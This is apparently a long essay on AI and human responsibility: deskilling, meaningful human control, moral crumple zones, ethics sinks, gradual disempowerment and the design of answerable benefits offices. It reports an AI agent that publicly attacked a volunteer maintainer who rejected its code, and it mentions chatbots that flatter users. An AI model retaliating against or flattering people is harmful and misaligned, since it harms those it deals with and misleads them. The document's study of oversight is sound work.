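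Colonoscopy resembles moral judgement in one respect. The doctor has to notice something small that is easy to miss, and Schuster and Lazar argue that noticing what matters is a moral skill. If doctors stop looking carefully because they rely on a machine, caseworkers might do the same. Better medical studies can test whether this happens to doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a prospective trial with doctors at different levels of experience. But a study would have to look at caseworkers, or people in similar jobs, to test whether it happens to them.

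### How much of the research is conceptual

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) shows how little research of this kind exists. The review collected 937 papers on how digital technology might harm people's thinking, of which 584 reported data. Only 21 of those 584 were about recent AI, and the rest were about older technologies such as television, smartphones and social media. Most of the 21 relied heavily on self-reports.

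Their short section on moral deskilling starts from Vallor's philosophical papers and describes the literature as mostly conceptual and narrative, with a few systematic reviews. The only study it mentions that collected new data is a 2023 classroom study, which was not fully randomised and found a modest effect. Many papers claim that AI erodes moral judgement, but much of this is the same argument repeated from paper to paper.

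Žnidarič and colleagues deliberately looked only for negative effects, so their review isn't a fair test of whether AI does more harm than good. Even so, they found hardly any evidence of harm to moral skill, which makes the shortage more striking. However, their searches for starting papers ended in August 2025, before most of the experiments on advice appeared. A lack of studies also doesn't show that the harm isn't happening, since hardly anyone has measured people's moral skill before and after they start using AI.

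### A study that could settle the question

A better study would follow people who make morally difficult decisions for a living, and benefits caseworkers would be a good choice. Suppose a government recruited 75 offices and randomly assigned 25 of them to each of three ways of working:

1. Caseworkers decide every application without AI.
2. Caseworkers decide every application after seeing a recommendation from an AI system.
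3. The AI system decides 95% of applications, and caseworkers decide the rest.

Each office would enrol ten experienced caseworkers and ten new recruits, 1,500 people in all. The recruits are essential because, if the argument from practice is right, AI will do more harm to people who never learned the job without it.

The researchers would test every caseworker before the study began and every six months afterwards, always without AI. Each test would be a set of realistic files, some containing an important detail that the form didn't ask about, such as bank records suggesting that an applicant's partner controlled her money. The main score would be the share of these details that the caseworker followed up. Supporters and critics of automation would agree beforehand on which details mattered, to avoid arguments about what counts as a moral mistake.

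She would also explain some of her decisions to an interviewer who argued against them, to show whether she could defend her view or change it for a good reason. Finally, she would take a call from an actor playing someone the office had wrongly refused. Raters who didn't know which group she was in would judge whether she listened, gave an honest explanation, admitted the mistake and did something about it. The researchers would also count wrongful refusals in each office's real work, to compare any loss of skill with the benefit to applicants.

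A rough calculation shows why the study would need so many people. Suppose caseworkers' scores for noticing details have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the researchers want a 90% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (10/20)² ≈ 84

Colleagues in the same office tend to resemble each other, so each person adds less information than this formula assumes. If the correlation between colleagues is 0.05, the number needed rises to about 122. The study would start with 250 recruits and 250 experienced caseworkers in each way of working, so it could lose half of them and still compare recruits across the different ways of working.

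The experiment should last at least five years, long enough for the recruits to become experienced and for people who learned the job before AI to forget some of what they knew. The AI system would improve in that time, but this wouldn't matter much as long as each group kept the same division of work. For the last six months, all the offices would go back to working without AI. If the caseworkers' skill returned within weeks, they had probably just stopped paying attention. If it didn't return, the loss would be much more serious.

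If recruits in the third group judged cases as well as those in the first after five years, this would be strong evidence against moral deskilling in this kind of job. If they did much worse while the experienced staff had hardly changed, an agency that looked only at its experienced staff would miss the problem. Results from the second group would show whether seeing recommendations harms people's judgement as much as losing most of the cases, or whether making the final decision is enough to keep them in practice.

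Researchers would need a separate study of people who ask chatbots about their private lives. They could randomly assign volunteers for a year to an assistant that tended to agree with them, one that asked how the other person saw things, or no assistant. They would then ask the volunteers' partners and close friends, without revealing the group assignments, how often the volunteers had listened to a complaint, apologised or changed their behaviour. The volunteers' own opinions would be a poor guide, since many people in Cheng and colleagues' study described the models that flattered them as fair and objective.

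## Whether people inside automated organisations can still answer for decisions

A five-year study could find that a caseworker's moral judgement has stayed intact even though she has no chance to use it at work. If her office gives her only a minute for each case, or no power to change the machine's decisions, her judgement does little to help applicants. Yet many proposals for governing AI depend on someone like her, because they allow a machine to recommend or decide as long as a person oversees it. That person can sometimes answer for the results, but sometimes she is only there to take the blame.

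### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners who wanted limits on autonomous weapons largely agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed account of what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They point out that a person can be present, and even able to intervene, without having the kind of control that makes her responsible. For example, an operator might press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

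Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man may see that he ought to go outside and help someone but be unable to leave the house, so his decisions don't respond to that reason. A man brainwashed by a cult may respond to reasons, but they are the cult's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, which gives them two conditions.

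Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts those reasons depend on, and to respond correctly when the situation changes. In one experiment, a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Its answers were right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

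Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. She must also realise that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. She needn't be the last person to operate it. A driver too drunk to steer is still responsible for a crash because he chose to drink beforehand. Similarly, someone who approved a machine months earlier can be responsible for what it does.

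*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a crash to which both conditions apply. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down until just before the impact. Federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

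The car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had an obvious reason not to run people over, and the car responded neither to that reason nor to the fact that made it relevant. The disabled brakes complicate the verdict a little, because if Uber's engineers turned them off to make the ride smoother, the car did track one of the company's reasons, though a much less important one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants is in control of it, and culpable. Someone therefore has to decide whose reasons count before judging whether a system tracks them, and the theory leaves that decision open.

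Tracing is harder to assess. The safety driver surely knew that people would blame her if the car hit someone, but she may not have known how badly the software could misread a person with a bicycle. The engineers probably knew more about the software, but they may have assumed that she would catch its mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar problem in an army, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, and commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They conclude that there is a responsibility gap, because no single person understands both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Uber would have avoided this gap if one manager had known that the brakes were off and recognised that they would have to answer for it.

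Even then, the dead woman's family might never have found out who that manager was. Tracing identifies someone who ought to answer, but it doesn't require that person to meet anyone the system has harmed.

The standard is also vaguer in practice than these two conditions suggest. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of writing on health care, found no consistent view of which conditions are essential. Tracing appeared in 17 of the works reviewed and tracking in 12. A hospital that promises meaningful human control therefore commits itself to little unless it specifies the conditions. Control can also weaken without anyone changing the rules. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that meaningful control increases with a person's practical skill and theoretical knowledge, so an overseer whose skills fade gradually loses control of a system even while she is officially in charge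 of it.

### Moral crumple zones

Within days of the Arizona crash, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but he didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and sold it.

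Her earlier examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off backup pumps that would have cooled the reactor. They thought there was too much water because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the tank they relied on instead gave a false impression. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging pipe that set off the accident. Newspapers nevertheless attributed the accident mainly to human error.

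On the Air France flight, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot handed over control, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane stalled and 228 people died. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back on. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. The autopilot had still worked as its certificate required, because it had given control back to the pilots, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

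Neither the pilots nor the safety driver was entirely innocent. Investigators raised the possibility that the driver had been streaming a television programme. But someone can be at fault and still take more than her share of the blame. Porter and colleagues distinguish overloading some people with responsibility from letting others evade it, and a crumple zone involves both. A court deciding whether the safety driver was a crumple zone would have to examine both her phone and Uber's decision to rely on a person to stay alert while the car did nearly all the driving. People tend to do this badly. Google's self-driving project concluded that it couldn't reasonably solve this problem and stopped planning for drivers who would take over in difficult moments, which shows that a company can avoid creating such a job.

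Elish chose famous accidents and looked mainly at American news coverage, so her cases show that operators can be blamed unfairly, but not how often they are. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered nothing. The technician had no way of knowing, and the public blamed the manufacturer. The overdoses became news nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the fault. Operators may be most at risk of unfair blame when an accident makes the news before anyone understands it.

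### What overseers do when the machine is wrong

Accidents can't show whether oversight usually works. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

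The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both characteristics. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Some worked alone, others saw a fair model's ratings, and the rest saw a generic model's. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well.

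The professionals didn't follow the AI very closely. Even when it rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed a fair model no more often than a generic one. But this small influence still changed who they chose. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men instead. The generic model also made them more likely to reject Italians. This happened even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

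This is good evidence that putting a person in charge of the final choice doesn't remove a machine's bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, says that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The study is weaker evidence about people who are trying to prevent discrimination, because the researchers paid the professionals to pick high performers, not to be fair. Many real employers do the same, though, and the follow-up interviews suggest that this matters. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, the 13 interviewees put the company first and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. Overseers with that attitude won't catch an injustice their employer is happy with, though they may notice when the machine departs from what the employer wants.

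Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion, meaning that people ignore good advice because it comes from a machine. Many earlier studies found the opposite, automation bias, where people accept a machine's advice too readily. Ben Green reports both in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). London police using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. By contrast, judges in several US jurisdictions often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

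Training people to be more sceptical of machines may not be enough, because a sceptical judge may reject the wrong recommendations. Most of the research Green reviews, all of it from before 2022, finds that people are poor at telling good recommendations from bad ones. He also mentions a more hopeful case, an evaluation of the Allegheny child welfare tool which found that staff had corrected many of its errors. They may have managed this because they had information about the families that the tool lacked.

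Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can get around this restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He argues that such policies make agencies feel safe about using faulty algorithms and help vendors and managers shift blame to junior staff. Under his proposal, before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that people can really oversee it, and then get public approval. Primary responsibility would move from the person who reviews each case to the people who chose the system.

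### Seventy-two seconds

A reviewer may be able to do little. Suppose an agency's AI system decides 400 applications a day, and one official has eight hours to check them. If she takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. If the system gets 1% of cases wrong, it makes four errors a day. The table shows how many errors she would miss in a 220-day working year at different detection rates.

| Share of errors she detects | Errors that pass each day | Errors that pass each year |
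|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 88 |
| 50% | 2 | 440 |
| 25% | 3 | 660 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 792 |

The table leaves out the correct decisions that she wrongly changes. Suppose she catches half the errors but also overturns 2% of the 396 correct decisions each day. She then fixes two decisions and spoils about eight. To do more good than harm, she would have to overturn fewer than one correct decision in 198. This gets harder as systems improve. If the error rate fell to 0.1% and she still caught half the errors, the limit would be about one in 2,000.

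To spend ten minutes on each file, the agency would need eight or nine reviewers. It could instead have one official read only the refusals. With 40 refusals a day, she would have 12 minutes for each, and these are the cases in which a mistake keeps money from someone who needs it. She would miss wrongful approvals, but these rarely leave an applicant without food.

Even if a reviewer caught as many errors as anyone could in 72 seconds per case, she would struggle to explain a refusal to the applicant. Her name would be on 88,000 decisions a year, and she would remember almost none of them. She could repeat what was on the screen, or open the file and assess the case from the beginning. If that second step isn't part of her job, nobody in the office has really considered the case.

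### When the machine seems to be the one responsible

An organisation can also hide the fact that nobody is answerable for a decision by treating the machine as if it were. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call this an ethics sink, which they define as a responsibility gap masked by the mistaken belief that something is a moral agent.

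One argument starts from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials follow rules and answer to superiors, who answer in turn to elected politicians. Officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions in return for secure jobs and little personal blame for decisions that follow the rules. This works only because officials care about things they could lose, such as rank, income and liberty. An AI system may behave as if it wanted to avoid a penalty, but its operator can change that behaviour or delete its memory of the penalty, so the threat of a penalty gives no lasting control over it.

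An ethics sink can develop when people forget that an AI system cannot take responsibility for a decision. Suppose a benefits office uses an assistant called Maya that writes in the first person. It wrongly refuses a family's claim, and the office tells them that Maya made a mistake, has apologised and has had more training. The family may feel that someone has taken responsibility, but nobody has said who approved Maya's rules or who will check the other refusals. This makes an ethics sink harder to notice than an ordinary responsibility gap, in which people can at least see that no one has answered them.

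Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI doesn't make such sinks inevitable, and that they result from choices about the technology and the organisation. They say an agency should keep clear and just human lines of accountability, and make sure that people can verify what its systems produce. They also say it should avoid AI that makes the agency less faithful to the law or less able to look after the public in the long run. The people who answer for decisions need discretion as well as something to lose, and a person in a moral crumple zone has something to lose but no discretion.

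They are too optimistic in saying that verification is always feasible in a bureaucracy as long as people can read what goes in and what comes out. Their example is a system that highlights where two documents differ, which an official can check by reading both. But a refusal may be wrong because of something the form didn't cover, such as whether a partner controls the applicant's money. Checking for that takes about as much work as deciding the case from the beginning, and an agency that bought the system to save money may not want to pay for it.

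It is also unclear how much moral agency there was to preserve if, on their account, a good official carries out orders as though she agreed with them. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they reply that officials still have to interpret vague rules, and do so with different moral outlooks. Some are strict, some are generous, and others are inclined to report wrongdoing. Together they correct each other's mistakes. An agency that replaces them with a single system may lose this variety.

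Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements make accountability impossible. They drew on 15 papers and 27 existing interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that prevent accountability. One is nominal responsibility, in which a person is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. Another, which came up only in the interviews, is that the people who build or run a system often know nothing about the standards that apply to them.

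OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, met 17 of the list's 20 conditions when tested. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library rejected code submitted by an OpenClaw agent. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-sounding name, a blog and a social media account, while the person who had set it up remained unidentified for more than a week. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. This comes close to an ethics sink, since the agent was the only party anyone could praise or blame.

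The study is a useful source of questions to ask about a system, but it doesn't show how common these conditions are. The interviews were originally for a broader project, the interviewees were AI professionals and not officials who review decisions, and OpenClaw is an unusually autonomous system. The evidence for nominal responsibility is only six passages, three from the papers and three from the interviews. "Impossible" is also stronger than what Nguyen and colleagues conclude. They say that most of the conditions could change if people changed rules or incentives, and that only a few, such as a machine's inability to feel remorse, can't be fixed. Somebody set up the OpenClaw agent, and a rule requiring operators to identify themselves would have given the volunteer a person to complain to. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore agree with Schmitz and Bryson that, for most of the conditions,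 people chose the arrangement and can change it.

### Losing whole institutions

Two further arguments hold that these choices may become much harder to make. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. The causal steps are roughly these:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
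2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles, and competition pushes companies and states to use it.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to look after them. States that live off oil revenue, and so depend less on taxpayers, are a partial precedent.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. A company with few human workers can use its wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
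5. People eventually have too little influence to reverse the process.

Automation affects answerability because governments have always needed officials and soldiers to carry out orders, and those people could refuse. If thousands of clerks think a new rule is cruel, some will delay it, complain or tell a journalist, whereas an automated agency would carry it out the same day.

The last step is the weakest, because people would still have votes, property and legal rights during the earlier steps and could use AI to defend them. Democracies already spend a great deal on pensioners, who mostly don't work. The effects of oil have also varied by country, and Norway, an established democracy before it found oil, remains one. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have working relatives, and that every democracy so far has needed most of its citizens. Both replies are reasonable, but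 they give grounds only for guarding against the last step, not for expecting it with confidence.

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press adapt and stay legitimate because people in them develop expertise, argue openly about decisions and learn to work together. They say AI harms all three. People lose expertise as they hand over the work that builds it. AI gives them an answer before they have had the argument that might have exposed a bad rule. It also isolates them, because they ask a machine what they would once have asked a colleague. An institution in this condition can't easily correct itself, people stop trusting it, and it eventually fails.

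Hartzog and Silbey's argument is weakest where it moves from damage to destruction. A newspaper whose reporters talk to each other less may be worse for decades without collapsing. They also attribute the damage to how AI systems are built, but a court could require its judges to write down their own view before they see an AI system's output. Schmitz and Bryson would call whether a court has such a rule a design decision. Researchers could test part of the argument by counting how often staff at similar agencies object to a rule, and how often the rule then changes, before and after the agencies adopt AI.

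Competition drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so an agency that never replaces its staff would contribute little to it. But the agency could still suffer the harm that worries Hartzog and Silbey if its staff stopped talking to each other.

### What an overseer needs

An official needs five things to answer for a machine's decisions about particular people, and each was missing for someone in the cases so far.

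| Condition | What it lets her do | Someone who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Change or stop the decision | Australia's aged-care assessors |
| Time | Form her own view of the case | The reviewer with 72 seconds |
| Information | See what the system missed, and learn how past decisions turned out | The operators at Three Mile Island |
| Competence | Tell a wrong output from a right one | The junior pilots on Flight 447 |
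| Contact | Hear from the person affected, and reply | The remote evaluator in Vallor and Vierkant's example of a wrong diagnosis |

Having four of the five may not be enough. The airline desk agent in the same paper had contact but no authority. An official with authority but no information will overturn decisions more or less at random, which can be worse than leaving them alone.

Staff may also have authority only on paper. A manual may say that they can override the system while their manager expects an explanation for each override and none for each approval. An inspector could look at how often staff override the system and what happened to those who did. If a reviewer has signed 88,000 decisions in a year without changing one, it is much more likely that she can't spot the system's mistakes or doesn't feel free to correct them than that the system is extraordinarily good. The inspector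 could test this by secretly adding a few wrong decisions to her pile, as long as someone corrected them before they reached an applicant.

Applicants whom the system has refused should be able to contact her, or a colleague with the same powers, and she should be told when a refusal turns out to have been wrong. She doesn't have to meet all 400 applicants a day, but without this contact and feedback she would have no way to discover that the form doesn't ask who controls the money.

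These conditions cost money, and an agency may decide that it can't afford them for every decision. It should then stop presenting the reviewer as the person responsible. When a family asks why nobody noticed that they had been refused by mistake, the manager who gave the reviewer 400 cases a day owes them an answer.

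## How AI systems can be designed to keep people answerable and practised

The manager who gives a reviewer 400 cases a day may owe an answer to a family who were wrongly refused, but somebody has to design a way for the family to reach him. The reviewer also needs work that exercises her judgement. Researchers have proposed designs for both problems, but most of these designs have had little testing.

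### Getting an answer out of an organisation

Kathryn, a hospital patient with endometriosis, was taking opioids for her pain when a member of staff told her she would get no more. Nobody told her why. She later discovered that her records included opioids for her sick dogs, which had given her a high score on a program that predicts addiction. Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023) use her case in *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* to show how hard it can be to work out who should answer for such a decision. Another company owned the program, which used data from the state, pharmacies and other healthcare providers.

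Their work is part of a University of Edinburgh project whose members include Vallor and Vierkant. Hatherall, Kekulluoglu and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible Agency Through Answerability*, present the project's aim as cultivating the moral ecology around autonomous systems. Its main technical proposal is a "mediator agent", a chatbot that carries questions and complaints from people like Kathryn to the organisation and brings back replies. The conversation can go through three stages:

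1. Explanation. The chatbot gives Kathryn the reasons for the decision, and she can correct any facts that are wrong. If it has no answer, it looks up who in the organisation has the relevant job and asks that person.
2. Action update. Staff check her correction and change the decision if they can. Sometimes a change would cost too much or come too late to help.
3. Remedy. The organisation offers compensation, a promise to change the software, or both, and Kathryn can accept, refuse or negotiate.

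An explanation alone would not have been enough for Kathryn. If the hospital had told her about the dogs' prescriptions, she would still have been in pain, so she also needed her treatment back. She could reasonably expect an apology too, because staff had stopped the treatment without giving a reason. Unless somebody changes how the program counts prescriptions, other dog owners will have the same trouble. Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues count apologies, restitution, promises and reforms as answers in *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*. They point out that people often answer to one another without having a good explanation. A hospital that can't explain why a neural network gave someone a high score can still reverse the decision and stop relying on the score.

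The team held 12 preliminary conversations and 13 interviews with people working in health, finance and government, followed by four focus groups of eight, to find out what answers people want. They tentatively found that people want to know how a system works, why it produced a result, and who else relies on it. The last question matters most in health, where patients may ask whether their own doctor uses the system often. People will accept answers from a machine when little is at stake, if the answers are accurate, short and open to follow-up questions. Professionals and members of the public differed on what counts as a harm, so an organisation that designs its complaints process alone may leave out complaints about harms it doesn't recognise.

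The team's prototype shows how the chatbot could handle Kathryn's case. When she types that the information is wrong, it connects her to a member of staff, and the hospital restarts her treatment. This is a demonstration, not a trial with patients. A later study, *Understanding user trust and expectations in answerable sociotechnical systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), found that offering explanations and remedies through such a chatbot did not change how much people trusted the organisation. But trust is a poor test of the design, because Kathryn could get her medicine back and still have good reason to distrust the hospital. More useful measures would be how many wrong decisions the hospital reversed and whether it changed the program.

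The larger risk is that the chatbot becomes another Maya, the imaginary benefits assistant that apologises so that no official has to. The Edinburgh team expects quicker and more consistent replies, and an organisation could easily achieve both by keeping complaints away from its staff. The chatbot should therefore pass on Kathryn's complaint in her own words, and any apology should come from a named person who has read the complaint and can change something. This will use staff time that the chatbot might otherwise have saved.

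Somebody also has to agree to be that person. Tollon and Vallor's 2026 chapter, *Entangling Ourselves with AI*, links the cultivation of responsible agency to what its subtitle calls "affirmative responsibility", and Tollon has lectured on taking responsibility where nobody is at fault. Before it starts using a program, a hospital could ask a senior doctor to agree to answer for the program's mistakes. She would need the power to switch the program off, and probably a promise that she won't lose her job over errors she could not have prevented.

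### Keeping people in practice

A doctor who can switch off a program still has to know when it is wrong. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) propose ways to protect people's competence at their work and their authenticity, both of which they may lose when AI supports their decisions. Authenticity here means that the values behind a decision are the decision-maker's own.

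Buijsman and colleagues would start with warnings. Radiologists learn to recognise when an MRI scan may be unreliable, for example because the patient didn't hold his breath. AI systems usually give no such sign. A hospital could add a program that alerts the doctor when a patient is unlike those in the training data, since AI systems tend to be less reliable in such cases. The program could also check for facts that the main system ignores. Their example is NarxCare, an opioid-risk program whose records can include painkillers bought for pets. A simple check for prescriptions from vets would warn the doctor that the score may be wrong.

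Dorsch and Deroy propose giving users a confidence score, but Buijsman and colleagues trust these scores less, because small changes to an input can make a system give a wrong answer with high confidence. They also say that popular techniques for explaining AI outputs have not helped people spot mistakes, and they admit that evidence for the warnings they propose is still lacking. Doctors will probably learn to ignore a warning that appears too often, and they also need to be free to act on it. Those who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare recommends are labelled as overprescribers and may lose their licences, so many will follow its score regardless of the warning.

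Buijsman and colleagues prefer to change the person's role where possible. People do badly when their main job is to correct a machine that does the same task. In one cited study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. People do better when they carry out the whole task themselves. For example, drivers who steer and control their own speed while the car nudges the wheel and pedal react as quickly as drivers without such help.

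The best evidence for this approach comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine each scan. Dembrower and colleagues replaced one of them with an AI system that worked independently of the other, and patients had further tests if either found something suspicious. This detected more cancers and saved much staff time. The remaining radiologist still made a full judgement on every scan, and so got as much practice as before. But the trial did not test whether radiologists kept their skill, and the hospital still had to pay one to read every scan.

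An office can get part of this benefit by asking a caseworker to enter her own decision before it shows her the machine's. This keeps her in practice at making decisions and lets the office track how often she changes her mind afterwards. If she nearly always switches to the machine's decision, she is probably entering a guess to get to the next screen.

Judging first also reduces the number of unjust decisions added by reserving some cases for people. In the earlier example of an agency with 12,000 decisions a year, practised staff decided 5% of cases unjustly and a machine 1%, so leaving staff a tenth of the cases added 48 unjust decisions. Suppose instead that a caseworker and the machine each decide those 1,200 cases, and a colleague settles any disagreement. If the caseworker's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, the two will make the same mistake in fewer than one case and disagree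 on about 71. The machine will be right in about 59 of those 71, so the colleague would be right 84% of the time by always siding with it. If he is right more often than that, the agency does better than the machine alone. At 90%, about eight of the 1,200 decisions would be unjust, compared with 12 for the machine alone.

It is optimistic to assume that the caseworker's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, because both may miss something the form doesn't ask about. Still, she can practise without harming claimants, provided that somebody can resolve her disagreements with the machine well. The agency should choose the reserved cases at random, so that she sees ordinary claims as well as unusual ones.

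Where people and AI have to share a task, as programmers often do, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular periods of work without the AI. Pilots and doctors already have to refresh their skills every year. One day a month without AI would take about 5% of a caseworker's time, and her office would handle fewer claims that day. Buijsman and colleagues knew of no results showing whether such training helps people catch an AI system's mistakes. They think this practice matters more for beginners, and cite a study in which students gave better feedback on each other's work with AI prompts but did much worse once the prompts stopped. A sensible office would have recruits learn the job without AI first.

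They don't think every lost skill is worth saving. Calculators made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters, because calculators almost never fail and people who learned arithmetic first still have a feel for numbers. An office could likewise safely let its staff forget how to calculate a pension by hand, but not how to tell that a claimant is frightened of her partner.

Authenticity is harder to protect, because people may not notice that their values are changing. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite, people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI system kept making the same mistakes after they stopped using it. In another, people wrote about social media with an assistant that favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side, but only 10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed noticed the bias. Buijsman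 and colleagues propose "positive friction", small interruptions that make people reflect. For example, a caseworker might write down in spring why she accepts late forms from people who care for a sick relative, then read her note in autumn before she refuses one. She may have a good reason to refuse it, but she will know that her view has changed. Buijsman and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether this kind of friction works.

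### A benefits decision with a named official

These ideas can be combined in the benefits agency that receives 400 applications a day. In the cheapest version, software decided everything and one official spent 12 minutes on each of the 40 refusals. The agency could redesign the process like this:

1. The software pays straightforward claims at once. It can't refuse anyone.
2. When it finds a claimant ineligible, or meets an application unlike those in its tests, it sends the file to one of five officials. Suppose this happens 40 times a day. It also sends them ten randomly chosen files that it would have paid.
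3. The official makes her own decision before she sees the software's result.
4. If she is inclined to refuse, she phones the claimant first, says what seems to be missing, and asks whether the form left anything out.
5. She can pay any claim that the software would have refused without asking her manager. If she wants to refuse one that the software would have paid, a colleague has to agree.
6. A refusal letter gives her name and direct number. Another official hears any appeal, and the result goes back to her.
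7. Each month the officials tell the manager which mistakes keep recurring. He has to change the form or the software, or explain in writing why he won't, and find other claimants who had the same problem.

The phone call comes before the refusal because a mistake is easier to correct then. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues argue in *Contestable AI by Design* that people should be able to intervene during an automated decision as well as after it. Under this design, Robert Austin would have spoken to an official before Texas turned him down, and would have known whom to call afterwards. A chatbot could still tell claimants which documents to send, since the Edinburgh research suggests that people will accept a machine's answer to that kind of question.

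The times in this table are invented, but they show where the extra work comes from.

| Task | Number a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding a file | 50 | 18 | 15 |
| Phoning a claimant before a refusal | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Taking calls after a refusal | 10 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Hearing an appeal | 4 | 60 | 4 |
| Reading the results of appeals | 5 officials | 12 | 1 |
| Total | | | 32.5 |

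If each official has six and a half hours a day for this work, the agency needs five officials, four more than in the cheapest version. At $60,000 each, the extra four would add $240,000 a year, or about $2.70 for each of the 88,000 applications. Deciding each day's 400 applications by hand, at 18 minutes each, would take more than 18 officials, not counting time spent on phone calls, so the agency keeps most of what it saved by automating.

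Whether the extra money is well spent depends partly on how many mistakes the officials catch. Suppose four of the 40 refusals proposed each day are wrong, and the new process catches three of them where the hurried official would have caught two. About 220 more claimants a year would then get money they are entitled to, at a cost of roughly $1,100 each, which for many families is less than a few months of benefits. If the new process catches no more mistakes than the old one, the agency is paying only for the conversations and the practice, and critics could fairly ask whether claimants would rather have the money.

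Each official would make about 2,200 decisions a year. A recruit who needs to make 5,000 to become good at the job would get there in a little over two years, while the caseworker left with fifty a year would take a hundred years. Many of the recruit's decisions would be hard, and the calls and appeals would show her how some of them turned out.

The design has a weakness at the third step. The software would refuse or could not place 40 of the 50 files, so an official who knows this may start each one expecting to say no. Including as many random files as these would add 30 files a day, or nine hours' work, which would require more than one extra official. The agency could try the ten random files first and check how often officials pay claims that the software would have refused. If they hardly ever do, it should add more random files. It could also introduce the whole process in half its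 offices and compare how many refusals are reversed on appeal in each half, though it would have to allow for the possibility that claimants who have an official's number appeal more often.

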